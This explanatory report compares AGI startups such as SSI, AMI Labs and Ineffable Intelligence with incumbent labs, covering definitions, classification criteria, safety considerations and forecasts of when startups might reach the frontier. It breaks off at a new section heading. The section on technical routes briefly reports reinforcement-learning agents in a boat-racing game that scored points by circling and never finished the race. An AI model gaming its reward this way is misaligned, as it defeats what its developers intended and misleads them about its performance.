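# AGI startups and incumbent AI labs: how the line is drawn and what it means for safety

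## What are AGI startups and incumbent labs?

AGI startups are young, independently funded companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or a more capable system, and have not yet produced a model that matches the best available. Incumbent labs are the developers whose leading models are already widely used. In late 2026, these are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A middle group of challengers, such as Meta and xAI, release their own models but trail the incumbents.

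An AGI startup can become an incumbent lab. OpenAI and Anthropic each began as a small research organisation with a very ambitious goal and no product, and Google DeepMind grew out of a similar London startup. Radical Ventures, a firm that invests in several of the new companies, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the "existence proofs" that investors cite when they back a lab with little to show so far.

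### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Generality is the hard part. AlphaStar, a 2019 DeepMind system, could beat the world's best human players of the video game StarCraft II (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). It could not have drafted a contract or planned a chemistry experiment. A single system that could do all three at a professional level would be a candidate for AGI.

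Definitions vary, though. OpenAI (2015) did not use the term AGI when it introduced itself to the public. It wrote of systems that might one day reach "human performance on virtually every intellectual task", a stricter standard than "most". The wording matters when analysts sort companies by declared aim, because a company can promise to automate scientific research without promising AGI.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. A system that outdid the best mathematicians, engineers and negotiators at their own work would qualify. Some companies name superintelligence as their goal instead of AGI. The mission of Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup, is "to make first contact with superintelligence", according to its investors Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

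A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, so a model can lose that status without changing. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a set of forecasts by the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, provides a workable test. A lab that releases models must have one in the top five on a recognised index. If a lab releases nothing, press reporting and independent experts must credibly establish that its model belongs in that class. Inkling, a model from the startup Thinking Machines Lab, fails the test because it entered the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, in thirteenth place among roughly a hundred models.

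Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), used to train a model. A rough estimate for a standard language model is six times the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Several laws use training compute as a threshold, which is practical because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested what the model can do.

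A safety framework is a company's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a framework might commit the company to check whether each new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon and, if so, to hold the model back or add safeguards. A system card is the document a company releases with a particular model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. In this example, the card would give the model's results on the biology tests and describe the safeguards the company added.

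Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. For example, Dean (2026) reports in *Our Seed Round* that Discovery Loop, a 43-person startup, has run more than 5,000 automated "improvement loops", in which AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) work on the company's own models and infrastructure. The startup has so far shared early results with only a small group of companies. Even if such a developer relies heavily on its models internally, it has no public launch to attach a system card to.

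### The three groups in late 2026

The incumbents are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Age and ownership have little to do with whether a lab counts as an incumbent. DeepMind is sixteen years old and belongs to one of the world's largest companies, while Anthropic is five and raised its first money as a startup. Google's place on the list is arguable, since FutureSearch's forecaster groups it with Meta and xAI as companies that cannot keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

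Challengers have working models, and most have many users. Meta funds its research with advertising revenue. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. Mistral, in Paris, and DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, have both published the weights (trained parameters) of models, so anyone with the hardware can run them. Challengers differ from AGI startups mainly in their record of releases, which gives outsiders something to test.

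Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest case of an AGI startup. Its website describes it as a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning that it will release nothing until that product is ready. When the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in July 2026, Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, still described SSI as a lab with no product. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) raised the possibility of a first product, but FutureSearch's forecasts, updated after mid-October, still treat SSI as a lab that deliberately releases nothing.

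Ineffable Intelligence has the same aim and a more specific theory of how to reach it. Its founder, David Silver, wants to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, instead of training on large amounts of human writing as today's language models do.

Other companies are harder to classify. Thinking Machines has released a model and sells a product, so it no longer fits the popular picture of a startup with nothing but a famous founder, but its model is well below the frontier. Discovery Loop is even harder to classify. Dean says its goal is AI that solves important problems in machine learning, science and engineering, and his announcement does not mention AGI. FutureSearch's forecaster includes the company among six "AGI" startups, then asks whether it is an AGI company at all. The reason for including it is that a system that automates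 machine-learning research could also train better models. Analysts also draw the outer boundaries differently. *The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026) puts SSI in the same class as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

### The order of foundings

DeepMind opened in London in 2010 and was, by Kahn's account, the first company whose primary mission was to build AI that could rival or exceed human intelligence. Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI started as a non-profit in December 2015. Its funders committed $1 billion, and its founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the first few years. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy, later left to found Anthropic, which dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. At least nine colleagues joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees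 Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Musk, who had co-chaired OpenAI, started xAI in 2023.

The current wave began in 2024. That June, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's founding research director and later its chief scientist, launched SSI with his OpenAI colleague Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). Reflection AI is a few months older, although its largest funding rounds came later. Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025, and by the end of that year Yann LeCun was leaving Meta to start AMI Labs. Silver left Google DeepMind for Ineffable around the same time. Dean, for decades one of Google's best-known engineers, started Discovery Loop with three co-founders in August 2026. Radical Ventures counts over 40 founders of new labs who came from Google DeepMind, more than from the other three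 labs in its comparison combined.

| Company | Founded | Leading founders | Group in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) | 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Incumbent |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others | Incumbent |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and others, from OpenAI | Incumbent |
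| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk | Challenger |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | Misha Laskin, from Google DeepMind | AGI startup |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy, from OpenAI; Daniel Gross | AGI startup |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | Mira Murati, from OpenAI | AGI startup |
| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | Yann LeCun, from Meta | AGI startup |
| Ineffable Intelligence | November 2025 | David Silver, from Google DeepMind | AGI startup |
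| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Jeff Dean and three others | AGI startup, though its stated aim is narrower |

Some of these dates are less exact than they look. UK company records that Kahn examined show that the entrepreneur Geordie Rose set up Ineffable in November 2025. Silver became a director only in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind.

People often found new labs because they think the existing ones are doing the work badly or dangerously. OpenAI's founders wanted an institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest", and they believed a non-profit could do this because it didn't need to earn a return. About five years later, some of OpenAI's own staff left to found Anthropic. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* traces the split to disagreements over safety, including how quickly to release frontier models, and Anthropic (2021) introduced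 itself as "an AI safety and research company". Sutskever left OpenAI after a failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and co-founded SSI. SSI's founders say that their business model keeps safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". They also plan to advance capabilities as fast as they can, provided that safety stays ahead.

Some founders left for reasons other than safety. LeCun had clashed with Meta's leadership over the direction of research and thinks that language models will not lead to human-level AI. Silver's case for Ineffable is also about method. Dean stressed speed in his announcement, saying the company wants to bring the benefits of science and technology to the world "much faster". In an essay on why researchers leave, Radical Ventures points to a split between rapid commercialisation and long-term safety, but adds that founders can use their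 new freedom either to prioritise alignment research (work on making AI do what its developers intend) or to accelerate capabilities.

### Where the word "neolab" comes from

Press and investors usually call the new companies "neolabs". *The Agent Labs Thesis*, a late-2025 essay from Latent Space, credits the word to Stephanie Palazzolo, a reporter at the technology publication The Information, and says that Deedy Das, an investor, helped to spread it. Palazzolo may not have coined it herself, since her newsletter for The Information from around November 2025 describes research-focused labs "dubbed neolabs" that hoped to outflank OpenAI and Anthropic. By January 2026 the Wall Street Journal was using the term for startups that "give priority to long-term research", as quoted in *Billion-Dollar AI Unicorns With No Revenue or Products* (McIntyre, 2026).

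The meaning of "neolab" has broadened as the term has spread. Kahn uses it for companies whose stated mission is superintelligence. Radical Ventures applies it to any startup that pursues long-term technical breakthroughs, typically under founders from leading AI companies or universities, and counts more than 40 of them. Leonis Capital, another venture firm, counts 119 that have raised money since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese edition of the firm's report. Its count includes robotics companies and companies that apply AI to the sciences. Many neolabs are therefore not AGI startups, and figures for neolabs as a whole cover many more firms than the handful that say they are building general or superhuman intelligence.

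Latent Space's writer dislikes the word for another reason, saying that being new "isn't a business plan". The writer proposes distinguishing "model labs", which mainly research and sell models, from "agent labs" such as the coding company Cursor, which build a product first and may later train their own model. This division doesn't match the one between startups and incumbents, since OpenAI, an incumbent, and SSI, a startup, would both be model labs.

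### Why a safety analyst might care

People who watch AI companies for signs of danger have limited time. Sorting the companies into startups and incumbents would help them decide where to look if it predicted which companies will first build systems with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out major cyberattacks unaided. The incumbents are the obvious place to look because they have the strongest known models. But Ineffable and AMI Labs are pursuing methods that differ from the incumbents' main approach, and FutureSearch's forecaster notes that AMI's progress would barely show up on the usual text-based leaderboards. It is unclear whether a startup could reach such capabilities first, and whether anyone outside it would notice.

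Whether a company is a startup or an incumbent might also predict whether it cuts corners on safety. SSI's founders argue that a company with no product to sell can put safety first. But a small company that is years behind and spending its investors' money might feel that it can't accept the delay. Incumbents have staff and revenue to devote to testing, but they also have customers waiting and close rivals. It is unclear which of these pressures is stronger, or whether that depends on the type of company.

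Outside researchers can probe a model that is on sale. If SSI builds a frontier model, FutureSearch's forecaster expects the first evidence of it to come from leaks and independent expert assessment, as it did for Anthropic's Mythos while that model was unreleased. Incumbents can also have powerful models that the public cannot use, so it is unclear whether AGI startups as a group are harder to examine than incumbents, or only those that choose to release nothing.

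## How do analysts decide which group a company belongs to?

Analysts have sorted AI developers by what they say they want to build, how hard they are trying to make money, the kind of investment they represent and their technical approach. The results often conflict. Anthropic, for example, is an incumbent, but it is also an independent company that grew on investors' money, and its chief executive avoids the term AGI.

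### Declared aim

The most systematic lists of AGI developers come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, in 37 countries. A project qualified if its developers called it an AGI project, or if they were trying to build something that researchers regard as AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. The surveys defined AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, which is a looser standard than matching people at most intellectual work.

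The 2020 survey started with the earlier list and its authors' own knowledge. It looked for more projects in the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, the proceedings of the AGI conferences and older technical surveys, and followed up suggestions from readers. It also used keyword searches on Google, LinkedIn, Crunchbase (a database of companies) and GitHub (a site where programmers share code). It counted a project as active if there was any public activity between 2018 and 2020, such as a paper, a blog post or an updated website. It did not require evidence of technical progress, because a team might do its research in private.

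The rise from 45 projects in 2017 to 72 in 2020 mostly reflects better searching. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied their new methods to 2017, they found that at least 70 projects had been active then. By 2020, 57 of those were still active and 15 new ones had started. The number of projects therefore grew by about 3%, compared with 60% if the original 2017 count is used. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence at the time, so Fitzgerald and colleagues estimated that about six more were operating out of sight in 2020.

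The survey left out teams that worked only on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. Deep learning was already too widespread to cover project by project. DeepMind and OpenAI made the list, but Google Brain, another of Google's research groups, did not, because the authors judged that it concentrated on narrow AI. Relying on stated aims therefore excluded one of the groups that did most to bring AGI closer. Its researchers had helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

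The authors recorded seven attributes for each project, using only public information.

| Attribute | What the authors recorded | Result for the 72 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | Type of organisation; a few projects had two | 39 private companies, 15 universities, 6 public companies, 6 non-profits, 3 government bodies, 7 with no institution |
| Open source | Whether outsiders could get the project's AGI code | 33 yes, 5 on request, 34 no |
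| Military connections | Any funding from, or work with, armed forces | 9 yes, 2 no, 61 unclear |
| Country | Where the leadership sat, plus partner countries | 32 led from the US, 5 from China, 4 from the UK, the rest spread thinly |
| Stated goal | What the project wanted AGI for; some gave several goals | 38 to benefit humanity, 26 to advance knowledge, 3 to make a profit, 18 unclear |
| Engagement with safety | Active work, acknowledgement or dismissal | 18 active, 12 acknowledging, 4 dismissive, 38 unclear |
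| Size | Full-time staff and other signs, such as funding | 30 small (about five people or fewer), 38 in three middle classes, 4 large (about 50 or more) |

The organizations fell into three clusters. The first was companies that said they wanted to benefit humanity and engaged with AGI safety. The second was university groups, which mostly talked about advancing knowledge and paid little attention to safety. Several of these groups took money from US military research agencies. The third was mostly small private companies with varied goals and no visible engagement with safety.

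The small private companies in the survey are the most like today's AGI startups, but the resemblance is weak. Of the 72 projects, 53 had roughly 15 full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Only DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects based in Lausanne counted as large. SSI has billions of dollars and, according to FutureSearch, about 50 people, which would put it on the edge of the large group. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that size is only a rough guide to a project's ability to build AGI, and indeed only two of their four large projects became frontier developers. The survey is therefore poor evidence about how careful a startup like SSI will be. Its safety figures are also limited because a company that worked on safety without publishing anything would count as unclear.

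Some projects also claim to pursue AGI without showing much evidence of it. The authors set aside another 39 projects, about one for every two that passed their checks, because they used terms such as "AGI" or "superintelligence" but showed little or no work on it. One was a program that plays checkers, and another was a date-and-time library for Python. A medical technology company and an investment platform had put AGI in their Crunchbase profiles. The authors suspected that some of these projects used the terms to attract attention, for example from search engines, but could not rule out private research.

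Other companies work on AGI but avoid the term. The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. His shorter list, in *Who's Involved?*, names nine companies that have explicitly said they intend to develop AGI or superintelligence, either in public or in a survey for the institute's 2024 AI Safety Index, which grades companies on safety. They are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and SSI.

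Anthropic does not strictly meet that test. Aguirre acknowledges that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI, prefers "powerful AI" and had not explicitly said that he wanted to build AGI. Aguirre includes the company because many people would regard the system Amodei describes as AGI. That is sensible, since a list of AGI developers without Anthropic would be of little use. But it requires the analyst to judge what a company means, and two analysts could reasonably disagree about a less obvious case.

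Stated aims also change quickly. Fitzgerald and colleagues examined Alibaba in 2020 and found no AGI project. By the time of Aguirre's list, which dates from around early 2025, judging by the models it mentions, Alibaba's chief executive was talking about reinforcement learning and more computing power bringing the company closer to AGI. All nine companies on the list except SSI had already released models. Stated aims can help identify who is trying to build AGI, but they do little to separate startups from incumbents.

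### Commercial intent

The two groups differ more clearly in their attitudes to money. In January 2026 the technology news site TechCrunch proposed a five-level scale for companies that build their own foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes). The scale measures how hard a company is trying to make money, whether or not it succeeds. TechCrunch put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini business at level five, for labs that already earn millions of dollars a day. It put World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional space, at level four, Humans&, which wants AI to work with people in groups, at level three, and SSI at level one. Thinking Machines looked like a four, but senior staff left that month, which put the grade in doubt.

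A scale of ambition can place two very different businesses close together. World Labs is one step below OpenAI and Anthropic, although Radical Ventures puts the revenue of those two companies in the tens of billions of dollars a year. An analyst can better judge how much a company depends on its customers by looking at its sales.

A company's ambition is also hard to judge from outside. In the 2020 survey, 45 projects were at for-profit companies, but only three gave profit as a goal, and three others rejected it. Fitzgerald and colleagues noticed that several companies that had said nothing about profit were marketing AGI as a business product. They concluded that many more companies were probably motivated by profit than said so.

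A lack of commercial plans may only mean that a company is young. Joshi and colleagues at the venture capital firm NEA expect investors in neolabs to wait five to seven years for a commercial signal. During that time, a lab that never intends to sell anything looks much like one that intends to sell something later. AMI Labs raised more than $1 billion without any plans to generate revenue, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. In 2015, OpenAI was a non-profit and would have been near the bottom of the scale. A company's current level on this scale does little to predict where it will be after a few more rounds of funding.

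### Investors' categories

Investors sort companies to decide where to put money, so their categories tend to follow ownership, size and expected returns. *AGI Research* (Javaheri, 2024) reports that in October 2024 PitchBook, a firm that sells data on private investment, put 74 companies in a single AGI category. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had raised the most money, followed by Databricks, which mainly sells software for managing and analysing companies' data. The category also included Sanctuary AI, a Canadian robotics company that had appeared in the 2020 survey.

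Javaheri contrasts "AGI startups" with large technology companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which invest in the startups and hire away their staff. By this division, OpenAI, Anthropic and the newer SSI are all startups. The line depends on ownership, but PitchBook's tables do not follow it consistently. They list Google DeepMind as backed by venture capital, with $61.3 million raised, although Google bought it ten years earlier.

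Grouping such different companies makes the totals hard to use. The median deal over the previous year was worth about $102 million, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had raised about $26 billion in total. Javaheri mentions SSI as a new startup but, oddly, leaves it out of the ten best-funded AGI companies, the last of which had raised $500 million. By Radical Ventures' account, SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its launch in June 2024.

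The term "neolab" was meant to identify the newer companies. According to *The Rise of Agent Labs* (2025), Stephanie Palazzolo, the reporter usually credited with the word, describes neolabs as exploiting new approaches to AI models and research that OpenAI and Anthropic "have overlooked". The examples include SSI, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI. Under this definition, a young company that only trained bigger language models would not be a neolab, however much money it had. The definition is hard to apply to SSI because the company has not said what its approach is.

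Venture firms have since used "neolab" in different ways. Radical Ventures separates neolabs from the frontier labs and estimates that neolabs have raised $40 billion. Only $15 billion of that went to neolabs pursuing general intelligence, so most of the money falls outside a study of AGI startups. Joshi and colleagues group companies by breadth. Their "frontier generalists" include SSI and OpenAI, but also AI21 Labs, which sells tools for summarising and rewriting text. They expect the neolabs that reward investors to be specialists with their own data and their own ways of checking answers in a field such as chemistry, which would make them almost the opposite of companies trying to build AGI.

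Analysts classify World Labs differently. Javaheri counts it as an AGI company. Radical Ventures uses it as an example of a neolab whose technique might lead to general intelligence. Joshi and colleagues describe it as a specialist in spatial intelligence and a leader in its category.

The venture firms Radical Ventures and NEA both own part of World Labs. Radical has also backed Decart and Inherent, two more of its examples of promising approaches, and NEA has backed Sakana AI and CuspAI, two more of the companies its partners call leaders. Each firm ends its analysis by inviting founders of neolabs to get in touch. Each therefore has a reason to define the category so that its own holdings look central, though this doesn't make its funding figures wrong. PitchBook has a different commercial interest because it sells data to investors. It ranks NEA third among investors in AGI companies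 by number of investments, behind the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the chipmaker Nvidia.

Nvidia's role makes it less clear what counts as an independent startup. Palazzolo reports in *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI* that Nvidia put $800 million into a single funding round at Reflection AI. Radical Ventures ranks Nvidia as the most active investor of any kind in model developers, and says that computing power typically accounts for well over half of a neolab's spending. FutureSearch says that Google is both a founding investor in Discovery Loop and its cloud partner. Such a startup can be legally independent and still rely on an incumbent's parent company for the computing power it needs to train models.

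FutureSearch's forecaster argues, more fundamentally, that the neolab category "conflates two different kinds of company". Some neolabs are trying to build frontier models. The forecaster sees Discovery Loop as mainly a customer for such models, because it coordinates automated research using models that other companies have trained. That distinction matters more for safety than the date of a company's first funding round, and none of the investors' categories captures it.

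### Technical route

Analysts can also ask how a company expects to reach its goal. The incumbents mainly scale up language models. A developer trains a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then improves it with reinforcement learning. At first, developers mostly rewarded answers that people liked. Increasingly, they give the model tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as coding problems or mathematical proofs, and reward correct ones.

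AMI Labs is pursuing world models, which are systems that learn how their surroundings work and predict what will happen next. Yann LeCun's version compresses what it sees into an abstract summary and predicts how that summary will change, without reproducing every pixel. If a robot is about to push a cup towards the edge of a table, a useful world model would predict that the cup will fall and could ignore the pattern on the tablecloth. The robot could then compare possible actions before choosing one. Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2, a model of this type from Meta, learned to move objects it had not seen before. In 2024, Javaheri had described the same approach as limited to completing images, so a technical classification can become outdated within a couple of years.

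Ineffable Intelligence wants its systems to learn from their own experience, an approach modeled on David Silver's earlier work on AlphaZero at DeepMind. AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games, and it beat Stockfish, the program that grandmasters train against. Silver hopes that the same kind of learning can produce superintelligence in the wider world, where winning is much harder to define.

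Discovery Loop's approach is automated research. An AI system proposes a change to a model or the software around it, tests the change, and keeps it if it helps. The improved system then proposes the next change. Radical Ventures puts two other startups, Recursive and Inherent, in the same group. A smaller group wants to combine language models with the kind of explicit rules and concepts that many AI researchers used in the 1970s. One of them, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million in March 2026, a tiny amount compared with the other companies here.

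Incumbents are pursuing most of these routes too, so the routes do not neatly separate them from startups. Google DeepMind announced plans for very large world models at the start of 2025, and its Genie 3 system turns written prompts into interactive scenes. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, sees about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big new ideas, according to Transformer. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer architecture, to look for new designs. FutureSearch points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both said publicly that they are trying to automate research and development, which is Discovery Loop's whole business.

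Language models and world models may not even be separate. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. They found that the model had formed an internal representation of the board, which it used to choose its moves. In a later experiment on driving directions in New York, a model predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but its internal map of the city contained impossible routes. A language model can therefore learn something about the world its text describes, though good predictions do not guarantee that what it has learned is accurate.

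Companies can also use technical labels to attract investors. AMI's own chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March 2026 that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding". Analysts should treat the "world model" label as cautiously as the word "AGI" in a Crunchbase profile.

### Seven companies compared

The table applies several of these criteria to the same companies, as they stood in late 2026, to show how much the choice of criterion matters. The frontier-models column uses FutureSearch's top-five test.

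| Company | Declared aim | Independence | Revenue | Public frontier model | Technical route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Superintelligence, and nothing else | Independent; Nvidia has a stake | None | No; no model released | Undisclosed |
| Thinking Machines | Often grouped with AGI companies; not on Aguirre's list | Independent; large computing deals with Nvidia and Google | Some, from a product and mid-range models | No | Language models |
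| AMI Labs | World models, as a path to human-level AI | Independent | None, and no plans for any when it raised its first $1 billion | No | World models |
| Discovery Loop | Automated research; AGI not mentioned at launch | Independent; Google is a founding investor | None reported | No | Automated research, using other companies' models |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Independent; close ties to Amazon | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Yes | Language models, plus automated research |
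| Google DeepMind | AGI | Part of Google | Comes through Google's products | Yes | Language models, plus world models and reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek | AGI | Private; grew out of a hedge fund | Some, from access to its models | No; its public models trail the best | Language models with published weights |

SSI counts as a startup whether analysts go by ownership, revenue or released models. The other six companies are harder to place.

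Anthropic's classification changes the most depending on the test used. If the test is ownership, it belongs with SSI and Thinking Machines rather than with Google DeepMind. If the test is revenue or having a frontier model, it is an incumbent. A strict test of declared aim might leave it out altogether but include DeepSeek, whose founder says he wants to explore "the essence of AGI".

Thinking Machines counts as an incumbent if analysts group companies by whether they sell anything, but as a startup if they group them by how good their models are. FutureSearch notes that its two public models scored 25 and 26 on Artificial Analysis' index in October 2026, when the top five scored between 54 and 58. Grouping companies by model quality also puts DeepSeek with SSI, even though DeepSeek has a long public record of releases and SSI has none. This mismatch is the main reason for a separate group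 of challengers.

Analysts who go by launch announcements would leave Discovery Loop out of the field, and those who go by technical route would separate AMI Labs from all the other companies. A study that compares "AGI startups" with "incumbents" could therefore reach different conclusions from the same facts, depending on whether it counts these two companies and where it puts Anthropic.

### Which criterion answers which safety question

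An analyst who wants to know which companies could enable serious harm in the next few months should look first at the strength of their models. By that measure, Anthropic and Google DeepMind belong together, even though one is independent and the other is part of a large corporation. But a test based on public models misses any powerful model that a company uses only internally. It also understates the risk from a company such as DeepSeek, whose models may trail the best but can't be recalled once people have downloaded the weights.

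A company's declared aim is more useful for looking several years ahead, because a company usually has to want a very capable system before it spends billions of dollars trying to build one. This criterion would have identified DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, when neither had a product to test. But analysts also have to look for companies, such as Discovery Loop, that describe similar work in other terms. They could find them by asking what a system could do if the project succeeded.

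The pressures on a company depend partly on who pays for its work. Google DeepMind can draw on the profits of a large parent, Anthropic has paying customers who expect new models, and SSI has investors but no customers. These differences show whose impatience a company's managers face, though not which company will be most careful. The TechCrunch scale adds information that revenue figures lack, because a company with no sales today may already be planning a launch. Lawmakers have tended to rely on quantities such as training compute or annual revenue rather than judge intentions.

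A company's technical approach affects whether existing safety methods will still work. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work at DeepMind, argues that language models are relatively easy to align because they start from human writing and pick up something close to ordinary human values, which developers can then adjust. A system that learns only from its own experience has no such starting point and may pursue its reward in ways that nobody intended. Transformer gives an example from OpenAI's early days, when researchers trained agents to play a boat-racing game. The agents learned to collect points by driving in circles and never finished the race.

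Marblestone's argument is plausible, but the boat race shows only that reward-driven systems can go wrong. It does not compare them with language models of similar ability. The difference between the two kinds of system may also be shrinking as incumbents use more reinforcement learning, although most of what their models know still comes from human data. If he is right, Ineffable Intelligence would need different safety methods from Anthropic even if the two companies were equally careful, while Thinking Machines, which trains language models, could use many of Anthropic's methods. On this question, it is more useful to group companies by technical approach, which puts Thinking Machines, a startup, with Anthropic, an incumbent.

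## Can the new companies reach the frontier?

A startup that never builds a dangerous model matters much less to safety than one that does. FutureSearch has estimated the chances that six of the new companies will reach the frontier, and it expects even the fastest to need more than four years. Its dates are very uncertain. The models that two of the companies have released are far behind the best.

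### The forecasts

For each company, FutureSearch forecast its computing power at the end of 2028, the date of its first frontier model, the total money raised by the end of 2028, and the number of senior staff hired from the three big labs by August 2027. The table gives the medians, with the 10th to 90th percentile ranges in brackets. Computing power is measured in gigawatts (GW) of electricity drawn by the hardware.

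| Company | Computing power, end of 2028 | First frontier model | Money raised by end of 2028 | Senior hires by August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 0.29 GW (0.06 to 1.09) | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) | $12.5 billion ($8 billion to $34 billion) | 3 (2 to 7) |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 GW (0.01 to 0.6) | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) | $7.6 billion ($3 billion to $18 billion) | 14 (2 to 31) |
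| Thinking Machines | 0.9 GW (0.15 to 1.8) | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) | $8.8 billion ($2 billion to $25 billion) | 6 (3 to 12) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 0.16 GW (0.025 to 0.75) | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) | $4.5 billion ($1.1 billion to $15 billion) | 7 (4 to 14) |
| Discovery Loop | 0.21 GW (0.01 to 1.15) | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) | $6.5 billion ($0.8 billion to $30 billion) | 12 (6 to 26) |
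| AMI Labs | 0.028 GW (0.003 to 0.21) | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) | $2.6 billion ($1 billion to $9 billion) | 2 (0 to 5) |

Under the top-five rule described earlier, FutureSearch counts a model as frontier if it appears even once in the top five of the Artificial Analysis index.

This is a harder test than being one of the five best companies, because Artificial Analysis lists the same model several times if users can adjust how long it reasons. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 alone took three of the top five places. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI held all five, so even Google DeepMind had none. Meta's best model scored 50.1 in November, according to FutureSearch, and did not make the top ten.

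The dates are therefore later than a safety analyst would want. A model's danger depends on what it can do, and doesn't shrink when a rival releases a better one. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* judged new models from Meta and xAI to be only months behind the leaders. A startup in the same position in 2029 would probably have a much stronger model than any on sale today, and would still fail the test. A company can also do risky work without a frontier model. FutureSearch reports that in November Reflection AI opened Laser, an autonomous tool for breaking into computer systems, to approved commercial partners who want to test their defences.

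FutureSearch has also published different dates for the same companies. In August 2026, its median for SSI was early 2029. A later page on SSI gives June 2030, and the comparison of all six companies gives April 2031. Its dates for Thinking Machines are June 2030 and January 2032, and for Reflection AI they are October 2031 and June 2034. FutureSearch forecasts with an AI system. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes this kind of system as a frontier model that another program guides through a long research process. Because the dates vary this much, the order of the first three companies means little. The gap of about eight years between SSI and AMI Labs is harder to dismiss.

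### Why the ranges are so wide

SSI's secrecy is one reason its forecast date is late. The forecast is for when outsiders establish that SSI has a frontier model, which SSI might have trained much earlier. FutureSearch thinks the lack of public testing could delay recognition for years even if the research succeeds. The late date is therefore only partly a prediction of slow progress.

The frontier is also moving. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the newer reasoning training. A startup must improve faster than the leaders to catch up, and small differences in its assumed rate of improvement can move the projected date by many years.

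Some of the companies may not survive as independent businesses. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in June 2025 and, when SSI refused, hired its co-founder Daniel Gross. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was discussing investing more in Reflection AI, buying the company or hiring its staff. FutureSearch counts a sale as the end of a company's own route to the frontier, which is why four of the six ranges end in "never". But a sale would give the company's research to an owner with more money and chips.

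The last reason is that much of the forecast is judgement. For all six companies, FutureSearch made a final adjustment towards later dates or "never", mostly because it thinks challengers struggle to match the incumbents. That is a fair reading of recent years, but there have been few serious challengers to learn from, and one of them, Anthropic, caught up.

### Money, chips and people

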